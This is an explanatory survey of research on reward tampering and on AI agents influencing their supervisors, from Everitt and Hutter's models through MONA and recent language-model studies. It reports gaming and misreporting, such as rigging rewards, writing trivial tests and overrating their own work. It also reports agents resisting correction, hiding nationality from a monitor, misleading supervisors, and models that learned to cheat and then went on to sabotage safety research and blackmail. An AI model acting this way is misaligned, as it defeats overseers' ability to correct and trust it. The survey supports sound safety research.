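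The robot could also compare what its supervisor said before and after the conversation. If the state includes whether the supervisor has changed their mind, five rooms become ten states, five with the old opinion and five with the new. The theorem requires more than ten states when five may be corrupt. With only ten, the robot has five reports of 0 and five of 1, and it can't tell whether the conversation misled the supervisor or corrected them.

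### Permanent corruption and false locations

Everitt and colleagues end their paper with open questions, two of which are relevant to human teachers. The first is what happens if the corruption function can change and the agent can influence it, for instance by building a delusion box around itself. The second is what happens if the agent can't observe its state, or if the signal about its state is false.

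The model can represent a change in the corruption function if designers add the condition of the sensor or supervisor to the state. But if the change is permanent, the agent can never return to the earlier states. Theorem 19 and the quantilisation theorem then don't apply, because both assume that the agent can get from any state to any other.

The method in the proof of Theorem 19 makes this worse, because it has the agent explore by acting at random. Suppose one of the robot's three actions permanently convinces the supervisor of something false. The chance that the robot avoids this action for ten steps is $(2/3)^{10}$, or less than 2%. Even with no incentive to do so, the robot will probably ruin its only source of feedback before learning much from it.

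False signals about the state defeat cross-checking in another way. Let $q = 1$, so that three places should be enough, and suppose only the shower is corrupt. The robot stays in the shower, but its location signal reads "shower", then "kitchen", then "hall". It receives the same false report three times and counts it as coming from three different places. All three votes are therefore wrong, even though there is only one corrupt place, which the theorem allows.

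Value reinforcement learning also depends on the agent knowing what state it is in. Suppose a chess agent has lost, but a faulty camera makes it believe that it won. Its reward sensor correctly gives -1 for the loss, but the agent attaches that reward to winning and concludes that its supervisor dislikes it winning.

### Does the consistency test separate informing from misleading?

A supervisor often needs an explanation to judge what an agent has done, so a good test would allow honest explanations and forbid deceptive ones. The consistency test only compares predicted rewards with merited ones, so its result doesn't depend on how the agent gets a rating.

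Suppose the house robot has sprayed the roof beams against woodworm, and the house now smells. Without an explanation, the robot expects a good rating with probability 0.3. If it explains about the woodworm, this rises to 0.9. A false story, for instance that a doctor recommended the spray, would also raise it to 0.9. Everything now depends on which ratings the designers used to set the robot's beliefs about what supervisors value:

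| What the robot does after spraying | Predicted chance of a good rating | Allowed if beliefs match uninformed ratings (0.3)? | Allowed if beliefs match informed ratings (0.9)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Explains honestly | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Tells the false story | 0.9 | No | Yes |

If the designers based the test on ratings from supervisors who hadn't heard an explanation, the test forbids the robot from giving an honest one. The robot can foresee that explaining will raise its rating above what its beliefs imply, which the test counts as tampering. Ratings from informed supervisors work better, because the robot is then allowed to explain but not to stay silent. This agrees with the 2016 paper's assumption that the two distributions match whenever the observed reward is accurate. But a false explanation also passes the test, because it produces the same ratings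 as the true one.

Designers could try to rule out the false story by hand, but they would then need to recognise deception in the agent's internal representation of the state, which is the kind of work the test was meant to make unnecessary.

The floor polish example shows how a deception that passes the test can mislead the agent. The robot assigns probability 1/3 both to its work meriting a reward of 1 and to receiving a rating of 1, so the test allows the misleading spray. If the rating is 1, the robot becomes certain that the supervisor wants dusted shelves, when they actually want a polished floor. If the rating is 0, it rules out dusted shelves, although this is still the right answer with probability 1/2. The robot thus rejects the true utility function with probability 2/3. As with the reversed chess sensor, the false feedback passes because its probabilities match those the robot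 expects for the true reward. This can happen even when the two rewards aren't equally likely, since 0 is twice as likely as 1 here.

The 2016 theorem still holds, so the robot gains nothing by using the misleading spray. But the earlier argument that such an agent won't tamper because tampering takes effort is less plausible for misleading people than for rewiring a sensor. A short lie can be easier than a full explanation, and a misleading impression may take no effort, as when a spray happens to smell of something else.

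### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides wireheading into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is that standard reinforcement learners, including AIXI, have an incentive to hack the system that supplies their reward. The solution is for the agent to judge possible futures with its current utility function, instead of predicting what the evaluator will report. The agent then doesn't rate a future more highly just because somebody has rigged the evaluator in it. Demski calls this an *observation-utility agent*, and Hibbard's utility agent works in much the same way.

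The problem becomes hard when the utility function is supposed to represent what a person wants. The agent can be uncertain about this and learn, as in CIRL, but its designers still have to define how much the person likes a plan. Demski observes that the agent can usually manipulate this quantity, often to the point of wireheading.

The chess agent with its sensor stuck at 1 is a case of the easy problem. The theorem shows that, under the paper's assumptions, value reinforcement learning solves this problem by making the agent equivalent to one that maximises a utility function. A robot that talks its supervisor into liking clutter is a case of the hard problem. The consistency test helps here only if the influence changes the ratings the agent predicts and the designers chose the right ratings for comparison.

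Demski argues that more feedback of the same kind may not be enough, using the example of a system that learns to build bridges. One version looks for camera images that resemble successful bridge-building, so it could play itself a video instead. A better version learns a model of the physical world and a rule for which physical situations count as building a bridge. But people labelled its training examples, so the rule "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building" fits those labels at least as well as the intended rule. Nobody can correct this with a counterexample, because they would have to label the same situation as both bridge-building and not bridge-building.

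Demski tentatively proposes asking people about invented situations, including worlds where nobody judges bridges. The two rules give different answers in those worlds. Demski compares this with the 2017 paper's discussion of other forms of feedback, since in both cases much depends on how the system gets feedback. But people could assess such a system only if it could explain its model of the world in terms they understand, and a misleading explanation would produce misleading answers.

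*Approval-directed* agents are another approach to the hard problem. Like the myopic agents in REALab, they choose each action for its immediate approval. According to *Stable Pointers to Value II*, this approach brings two new difficulties: whether to trust the agent's learned model of the person's judgement, and how such an agent could compete with agents that plan ahead.

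## How did later models treat a teacher who can be influenced?

Later models made the supervisor part of the world that the agent acts on. In these models, persuading someone, hiding something from them or choosing whom to ask is an ordinary effect of an action, so researchers can prove whether the agent gains by it. From 2018 to 2021, researchers looked for designs under which the agent gains nothing. A 2024 model also allows the supervisor's wants to change, but researchers found no rule for handling this that works in every case.

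### A search for weak points

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter draw a graph of everything between the state of the world and the agent's reward, with an arrow from each part to whatever it affects. They then ask whether each part could be wrong or misleading, and whether the agent could change it.

They do this for three ways of supplying reward. Programmers can write a reward function in advance and leave it unchanged. A person can give reward directly, such as with a remote control. Or a person can supply data, such as demonstrations or comparisons, from which a component called the *reward predictor* keeps learning a reward function.

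Direct reward from a person does badly. In one of their examples, a household robot leaves its owner's secure remote control alone and takes the owner's vinyl records hostage, breaking one whenever the reward falls below the maximum. The owner sees exactly what is happening and wants the same things as before, but has to press the button anyway. Everitt and Hutter prefer the reward predictor, although it has weak points too:

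| What the agent changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal or the reward predictor | A system administration program finds the variable that holds its reward, raises it and encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it | Score imagined futures with the present reward function |
| Its own observations | A surveillance agent that earns reward for less crime blacks out its cameras | In part, new data from the supervisor |
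| What the supervisor sees | The agent plants news stories about how much it has improved the world | Control how future data counts |
| The supervisor | The agent supplies a drug that makes people approve of anything | Control how future data counts |
| The data | A city's AI learns from residents' online feedback and submits feedback of its own | Control how future data counts |

The remedy in the first row is the same as Demski's for the easy problem of wireheading.

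Everitt and Hutter treat the last three rows as one problem, *data corruption*, because a misled supervisor, a drugged supervisor and a forged message all do their harm by giving the reward predictor bad data. The remedy depends on which data the agent uses when it scores an imagined future $h$. Let $D$ be the data so far, $D'$ the data the agent expects to receive on the way to $h$, and $\tilde D$ the data it would have received by following some fixed default policy. If $RP(h \mid D)$ is the predictor's score for $h$ after learning from $D$, the options are

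$$R_{\text{stationary}} = RP(h \mid D), \qquad R_{\text{dynamic}} = RP(h \mid D, D'), \qquad R_{\text{counterfactual}} = \mathbb{E}\big[RP(h \mid \tilde D)\big].$$

A stationary agent gains nothing directly from corrupting future data, because its calculation doesn't include that data. But it also ignores corrections it can predict. If it has worked out that people object to stealing, but the reward predictor hasn't learned this yet, it will steal until people complain.

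A dynamic agent would anticipate the complaints and take into account any data it could fake. Everitt and Hutter describe a reward predictor that works like a lookup table, and a policy that keeps adding entries assigning the current history a reward of 1. If the true reward is always below 1/2, this policy scores at least twice as well as an honest one.

A counterfactual agent avoids both problems, since its actions can't change what would have happened under the default policy. However, it has to do extra computation, and it can't ask for a particular piece of information. It gets useful data only if the default policy would have led to situations that produce it.

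To remove the dynamic agent's incentive, Everitt and Hutter use the policy version of the consistency test, which allows only policies that leave the reward predictor's beliefs unchanged on average. They first describe this as an average over everything that might happen, but the proof needs the beliefs to balance for every sequence $h$ of actions and observations separately:

$$\sum_{D'} \xi(D' \mid h, \pi)\, \hat\xi(R \mid D, D') = \hat\xi(R \mid D),$$

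where $\xi(D' \mid h, \pi)$ is the agent's probability of receiving data $D'$ if policy $\pi$ leads to $h$, and $\hat\xi(R \mid D)$ is the predictor's probability that reward function $R$ is right. This is much like the 2016 condition, which had to hold in every state.

The theorem shows only that the agent is indifferent between two policies that produce different data but lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities. The agent therefore has no *direct* incentive to corrupt the data. Everitt and Hutter admit that the comparison is somewhat contrived, since an agent with better data would normally act differently.

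They also describe an *indirect* incentive that none of this removes. Suppose an action overwrites the next batch of data to indicate that repeating the action earns the maximum reward. An agent that takes it once by accident may keep taking it forever, even if it uses the stationary function. Decoupled feedback can help by teaching the predictor beforehand that the action is worthless, but one can always define a more corrupting action that also overwrites those lessons.

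### Learning that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that a learning process should have, using the example of a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and banking is the easier way to earn reward.

They describe a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that it gives each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles which reward function is right, and the history only reveals which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be probabilities $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$, one set for each possible environment $\mu$, such that

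$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The process is *unriggable* if the agent can't push the result in a direction it has chosen. Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$ be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after $h$. From any point $h_m$ in a history, the expected final average

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\, e_\rho(h)$$

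must be the same for every policy $\pi$.

The child's case can have both properties, one or neither, depending on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | Yes | Yes |
| Either answer with equal probability, independently of each other | Yes | No |
| The mother "banker" and the father "doctor", for certain | No | No |

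In the last row, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. In the middle row, that choice can't make banking more likely, because both parents are equally likely to recommend it. But if the parents happen to disagree, the right answer still depends on which one the child asks, so the state of the world alone doesn't determine it.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because its expected result depends only on the probabilities of the environments, not on the agent's policy. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The agent behaves identically under both, because the value of a policy depends only on that expectation.

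This converse is weaker than it sounds, since the matching process may use reward functions that no teacher had in mind. With independent parents, it assigns $\frac32 R_B - \frac12 R_D$ to the world where both say "banker", where $R_B$ rewards banking and $R_D$ rewards medicine. It assigns an equal mixture to the worlds where they disagree. When the child asks the mother and hears "banker", two worlds remain possible, and their average is

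$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B,$$

as it should be. The algebra works, but neither parent wanted the child to lose reward for practising medicine.

An agent with a riggable learning process can choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, with 1 subtracted from either if the child asks the mother. She will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so the child asks her and gets 9 instead of 1. But asking her lowers the reward for becoming a banker from 10 to 9 and for becoming a doctor from 1 to 0. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that every riggable process can be made to cause one by relabelling the reward functions in a way that preserves mixtures.

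### How unriggability compares with the 2016 condition

The 2016 design for value reinforcement learning forbids actions that would make the agent's expected posterior differ from its prior. An unriggable process has a similar property, in that the average reward function the agent expects to hold after any action is the one it holds now. Because this is true of every action, none has to be forbidden. The 2016 condition must also hold in each state separately, whereas unriggability requires only an average over what might happen next.

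Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent can benefit from changing how its goal is set, even if it can't change the probability of each goal. In their example, an agent is about to play chess. A coin flip decides which side it plays, and its goal is to make that side win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goals without reversing the sides, so that it has to make its opponent win. Either way, its goal will be a win for white with probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the goals, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

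A reversed sensor could pass the 2016 test in a similar way when two utility functions were equally likely, but the agent gained nothing from the reversal. This agent gains because the coin also determines which side it plays. The stronger form of Armstrong's 2015 principle, which requires the balance to hold given any fact, would rule this out, because given that the coin lands heads, reversing the goals changes the probability that white should win from 1 to 0. Making the process uninfluenceable is not enough either. By the partial converse, some uninfluenceable process gives the agent the same reason to lose on purpose, so a good design also depends on which facts determine the reward.

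### Asking what the teacher would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent has to maximise whatever reward function someone writes on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The agent will write the note itself. It gains nothing by forging the note if it instead has to maximise the reward function someone *would have* written had nobody turned the agent on. This generalises the counterfactual reward function of the 2018 report.

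The experiment used Q-learning on a small grid. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. It can visit the father, one square away, or the mother, two squares away. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | True reward of the counterfactual agent |
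|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it already knows, because only an answer it has heard can change its reward function. In the second row, it avoids both parents because hearing an answer could change its reward function. Until it asks, it can count the money as half right.

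This theory covers an agent's choice of whom and what to ask, which the 2016 and 2017 models left out. But Armstrong and colleagues think that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle nearly everything in advance. They would also need to define what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The grid doesn't show how hard this is, because the programmers built both definitions into it.

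### Tracing the agent's reasons through a diagram

In 2019, Everitt and Hutter first released a paper that replaced their 2018 report. The 2021 version, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues), renames several older ideas. In the new names, RF stands for reward function and TI for time-inconsistency, meaning that the agent's plans change because its reward function does.

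| Name in 2021 | Earlier name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Current-RF optimisation | Simulation optimisation | Scoring imagined futures with the present reward function |
| TI-considering | Realistic, or corruption-aware | Planning for later changes to the function |
| TI-ignoring | Corruption-unaware | Planning as if the present function would stay in charge |
| RF-input tampering | The delusion box problem | Falsifying the reward function's information about the world |

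The 2021 paper uses *causal influence diagrams* to analyse agents. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if the diagram has a chain of arrows from one of the agent's decisions, through that thing, to a reward. If every chain from that thing to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason for influencing it is to get better information. A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible effect.

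Everitt and colleagues apply this to a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The supervisor wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The supervisor corrects the function when the agent passes by. The agent can also flip the rewards itself by walking onto two special tiles.

At step $t$, the agent takes action $A_t$ in state $S_t$, and the installed reward function $\Theta_t$ gives reward $R_t$. The supervisor hopes that the agent will earn reward through $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. The agent can also use the chain $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, which is tampering with its reward function. Tampering includes rewriting the function's code and influencing the feedback that trains it, so it covers persuading the supervisor.

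Current-RF optimisation breaks this chain by making $R_2$ depend on $\Theta_1$, which the agent received before it acted. A longer one remains, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$. If the function changes, the agent's later self will pursue something else, and the present agent may want to prevent that. Whether it does depends on how it plans:

| Design | What the agent does in the grid | Main cost |
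|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Makes both objects pay, then collects both | Tampers |
| Current-RF, TI-considering | Avoids the supervisor and gathers rocks | Resists correction |
| Current-RF, TI-ignoring | Passes the supervisor and gathers diamonds | Doesn't protect its function from accidents |
| Direct learning | Visits the supervisor at once to find out what they want | Designers must say how feedback relates to wants |
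| Counterfactual reward function | Predicts what the supervisor would have installed, and gathers diamonds | May ignore a real correction |

*Direct learning* treats what the supervisor wants as fixed but unknown, and everything they say as evidence about it, as CIRL does. Under the paper's assumptions, the agent's only incentive is to make this evidence more informative. It has no reason to flatter the supervisor into a wrong answer, but it could still interrogate them by force. As with CIRL, designers also face the difficulty of specifying how likely the supervisor is to give each piece of feedback, depending on what they want. Designers often assume that people choose roughly rationally, which is a poor description of somebody the agent has manipulated.

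The counterfactual agent avoids that difficulty if it can learn how the supervisor's feedback is normally produced. However, it may disregard a correction that the supervisor would not have made under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent learn in one of these ways but ignore the prospect of changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can then switch it off without the agent resisting.

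The results also assume that the supervisor's feedback affects nothing except what the agent learns. If a complaint about the roof also brings in a builder, the agent has a reason to influence the complaint that is unrelated to its reward function. This assumption will often fail with human teachers.

### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent can falsify the information that goes into its reward function without changing the function itself. In a second version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. The function counts the diamonds in the camera's view, so the agent covers the view with pictures and goes to the goal area. None of the remedies above prevents this, because even an unchanged function will reward the agent for false information.

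Everitt and colleagues discuss two solutions. One is a reward function that has access to the full history of actions and observations, so that it could reward only an agent that has done the right things. In the grid, the right things are moving one step up, moving some steps to the right and then stopping. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but writing it is usually harder than programming the policy.

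The other solution develops Hibbard's idea from 2012. The reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image. An agent that has taped up a picture of a diamond doesn't believe there is a diamond, so it earns nothing. The house robot would likewise have no reason to sweep dirt under a rug, since it knows where the dirt is.

But the reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, a requirement Everitt and Hutter had hoped to avoid in 2016. Retraining can change how those beliefs are represented, and can even reverse the order. One world model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and the retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still assumes the old order will encourage the opposite behaviour.

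The 2021 paper states its assumptions much more clearly than the earlier work, but it only makes claims about which incentives a diagram permits. Everitt and colleagues leave others to turn these designs into practical algorithms and test them. They also assume the intended task never changes, so they do not address an agent that changes what its supervisor wants.

### When the supervisor's wants change

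Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, adds the person's state of mind $\theta$ to an ordinary decision process. It includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and an action can change both the state of the world and the person:

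$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

The same event can now be good according to one state of mind and bad according to another. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

Bob's recommender system illustrates this. It can show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which lets him return to normal. Normal Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at -100 and never wants to see them, even if he should become a believer. Believing Bob rates the same action at 100 and always wants more. No policy is best for both, so designers have to decide whose rating counts:

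| Whose rating counts | If Bob starts out normal | If Bob starts out a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him | Keep him a believer |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone | Keep him a believer |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him | Keep him a believer |

The last row is calculated from the example's numbers. Under the first objective, the system loses 100 at the first step by converting Bob and gains 100 at every later step, so it benefits whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this objective, because they count each click when the user makes it.

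Judging everything by Bob's original wants locks those wants in, although it seems safer. A system does roughly this if it learns a reward model once and then optimises it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

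Following a person's original wants can also require influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him to start, and he would then find that he dislikes being a poet. According to his original reward function, the assistant should still motivate him.

Designers face the same choice with the house robot that persuades its supervisor to like clutter. Carroll and colleagues point out that the choice can't be settled mathematically, because the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome. For example, if the system gave Bob jazz instead of conspiracy theories, he might dislike the first record and love the rest.

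Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each either rewards influence that people would object to or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. One of their own proposals rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. By that standard, the system should not convert normal Bob, because his two possible selves disagree about the conversion. But this standard also rules out much ordinary help, since people often come to value something only after trying it.

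"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that there may be no general definition of the best behaviour when what people want can change. It expresses cautious optimism because people manage to help each other acceptably without such a definition. Its model, the DR-MDP, covers changes in what people want, which the earlier models left out, as well as changes in belief, but it doesn't specify which changes designers should permit.

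### Planning only one step ahead

A system gains from converting Bob only if it plans ahead. A system that considers only one step would leave normal Bob alone, because showing him the first conspiracy theory reduces its reward by 100, but it would keep showing them to a Bob who already believed. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe shortening the planning horizon as a useful but imperfect way to limit influence, and warn that it can create other incentives to influence people.

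*MONA*, the myopic training method mentioned earlier, builds on this lever. In state $s$, its agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only the kind that the overseer recognises as useful.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who developed the method, use a causal influence diagram to compare the incentives of an ordinary agent and a MONA agent. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present step, including the overseer's approval. The MONA agent therefore gains nothing by influencing a supervisor today to get better ratings tomorrow, but it does gain by making today's action sound better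 than it is. For example, the method doesn't prevent an agent from telling users what they want to hear in a single answer.

They tested MONA in three settings:

| Task | How ordinary training goes wrong | What the designers want |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Writes correct but trivial tests | Varied tests that represent the problem |
| Review a loan application under a monitor that looks for mentions of nationality | Hides the nationality in a code and uses it for the decision | A decision that doesn't use nationality |
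| Push a block to a target in view of a camera | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Scoring with one block |

The programming task is the closest to influencing a teacher, because the agent writes some of the tests it is graded on. It is rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they cover. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. Over ten training runs of each agent, the MONA agent got a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.

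Ordinary training led to the multi-step cheating in all three settings, and MONA avoided it without any way of detecting it. The agents also learned well from fairly noisy forecasts. But the forecasts must not depend on how the action turned out, because multi-step cheating could return when Farquhar and colleagues allowed this.

These tests are small. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, and lasted only two steps, while the longer task was a toy grid. The researchers also built each setting so that a trick would be rewarded. The results show that the method can remove an incentive its designers know about, but they give much less evidence about how it performs on long tasks where nobody has foreseen the trick.

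The drawback is that the agent also gives up good plans that its overseer can't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to expert commentators but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for later systems that might find strategies too complex for people to judge. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered limited in their capacity for harm.

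## Do trained systems tamper with their feedback as the models predict?

Some trained systems do tamper with their feedback, but this alone doesn't show that they are trying to get reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a system may repeat tampering that was rewarded before without representing reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning normally works this way, and that a trained system will mainly aim at something other than reward.

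### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants it?

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the robot works out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to do so again, but its training has given it no reason to want that. If it has come to aim at clean rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer cleans.

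Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not make reward their aim. Evolution selected organisms that passed on their genes, but this did not make passing on genes their aim. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. Theorems show that certain learning algorithms always end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the theorems assume that the agent tries everything, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

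Turner concedes that a robot that happens to press the button early in training will learn to press it more, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects. He agrees that AIXI would wirehead, since it maximises reward by definition, but he knows of no real training process that leads towards AIXI. In a note added in 2023, he restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. He had not analysed language models that learn from text before they learn from reward. He also allows that training on many different tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, because that helps with all of them, while each task-specific skill helps with only a few.

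A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a later essay by Turner, pointed out that some working systems do maximise reward directly. Programs like AlphaGo search ahead for high-reward moves and then train a network to imitate the results of the search. The commenter expected AI systems to develop in this direction. Turner agreed with much of this but didn't count AIXI as an architecture that anyone has produced.

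### What the objection leaves standing

The 2016 theorem is about an agent that predicts the reward of each action and takes the action with the highest expected value. A trained network that doesn't choose actions this way lacks the incentive that the theorem removes. The consistency test may not apply to such a network either, because the test compares an agent's predictions of reward with its beliefs about what each state merits, and the network may contain neither.

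The failures in the 2017 paper can happen without any plan to get reward. The Q-learning agent on the 25-tile grid wandered onto the false tile, received a reward of 1 and learned to return. Turner's account of reinforcement would predict both this and the boat circling the lagoon. His advice to keep the button out of reach would here mean keeping the agent away from corrupt states, which designers can only do if they know which states are corrupt.

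Almost any trained system that settles on a false reward is therefore evidence for the 2017 model, even if it acts only from habit. Evidence for the 2016 argument has to show that a system chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward, and that it would act differently if its expectations changed.

### Language models that falsify their scores

In an early search for reward tampering in language models, Carson Denison and others trained models in 2024 on a carefully designed series of tasks to see whether flattery would lead to tampering. It did so only in very rare cases, according to Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

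Tampering is far more common when the false reward is easy to reach. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, do a task and then grade their own answers between 0 and 1. The reward was this grade in one condition and an outside measure of quality in another. When Llama's own grade was the reward for writing summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. With the outside reward, quality was about 0.20.

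Llama overrated its summaries by about 0.92 when its grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect, so only part of the inflation came from the incentive. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method of the kind Turner's essay covers. The models could give high grades from the first round, and high grades were always rewarded, so reinforcement alone can explain why the behavior became a habit. The experiment doesn't show that either model had a concept of reward.

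In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of *reward hacking*, which means getting reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Monte MacDiarmid and others trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that the models could pass without solving the problem. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their trainers' aims. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when a narrow fault spreads to broad bad behaviour. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model in its training prompts that cheating is acceptable.

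Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The model could still pass, for example by ending the program before any test ran, and its prompt hinted at such tricks. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it cheated nearly every time by the end of training. It also behaved worse in unrelated tests, including ones where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague. Its behavior on these tests did not worsen in runs where it never learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, the model cheated but scored about as well on the unrelated tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

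They also tried to prepare a model by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Its outputs then described cheating favourably, but once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

Researchers have not yet settled how reliably cheating spreads into other behaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute. Misalignment was rare and the margins of error were wide, so they think they can conclude little about inoculation either way.

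These models could have learned to cheat from reinforcement alone, since they had hints and every successful trick was rewarded. The spread to other misbehaviour is harder to fit into the theory, because the 2017 paper measures only the true reward an agent loses in its own environment. It can't represent a case where false reward on coding tasks makes a model more willing to blackmail somebody. The effect of inoculation also fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever led to the behaviour. The same tricks earned the same reward with and without the extra sentence in the prompt, but the models learned different things from them.

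### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that pursues what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing the model's beliefs. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and at OpenAI.

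They train two copies of a model on artificial documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a coding style $f$ and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse this. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the first copy uses style $f$, and $R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$ is how often the second does, then the difference

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

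is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the other party. The documents need to describe both parties. When Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about only one party, their test models inferred that the others wanted the same thing.

They checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

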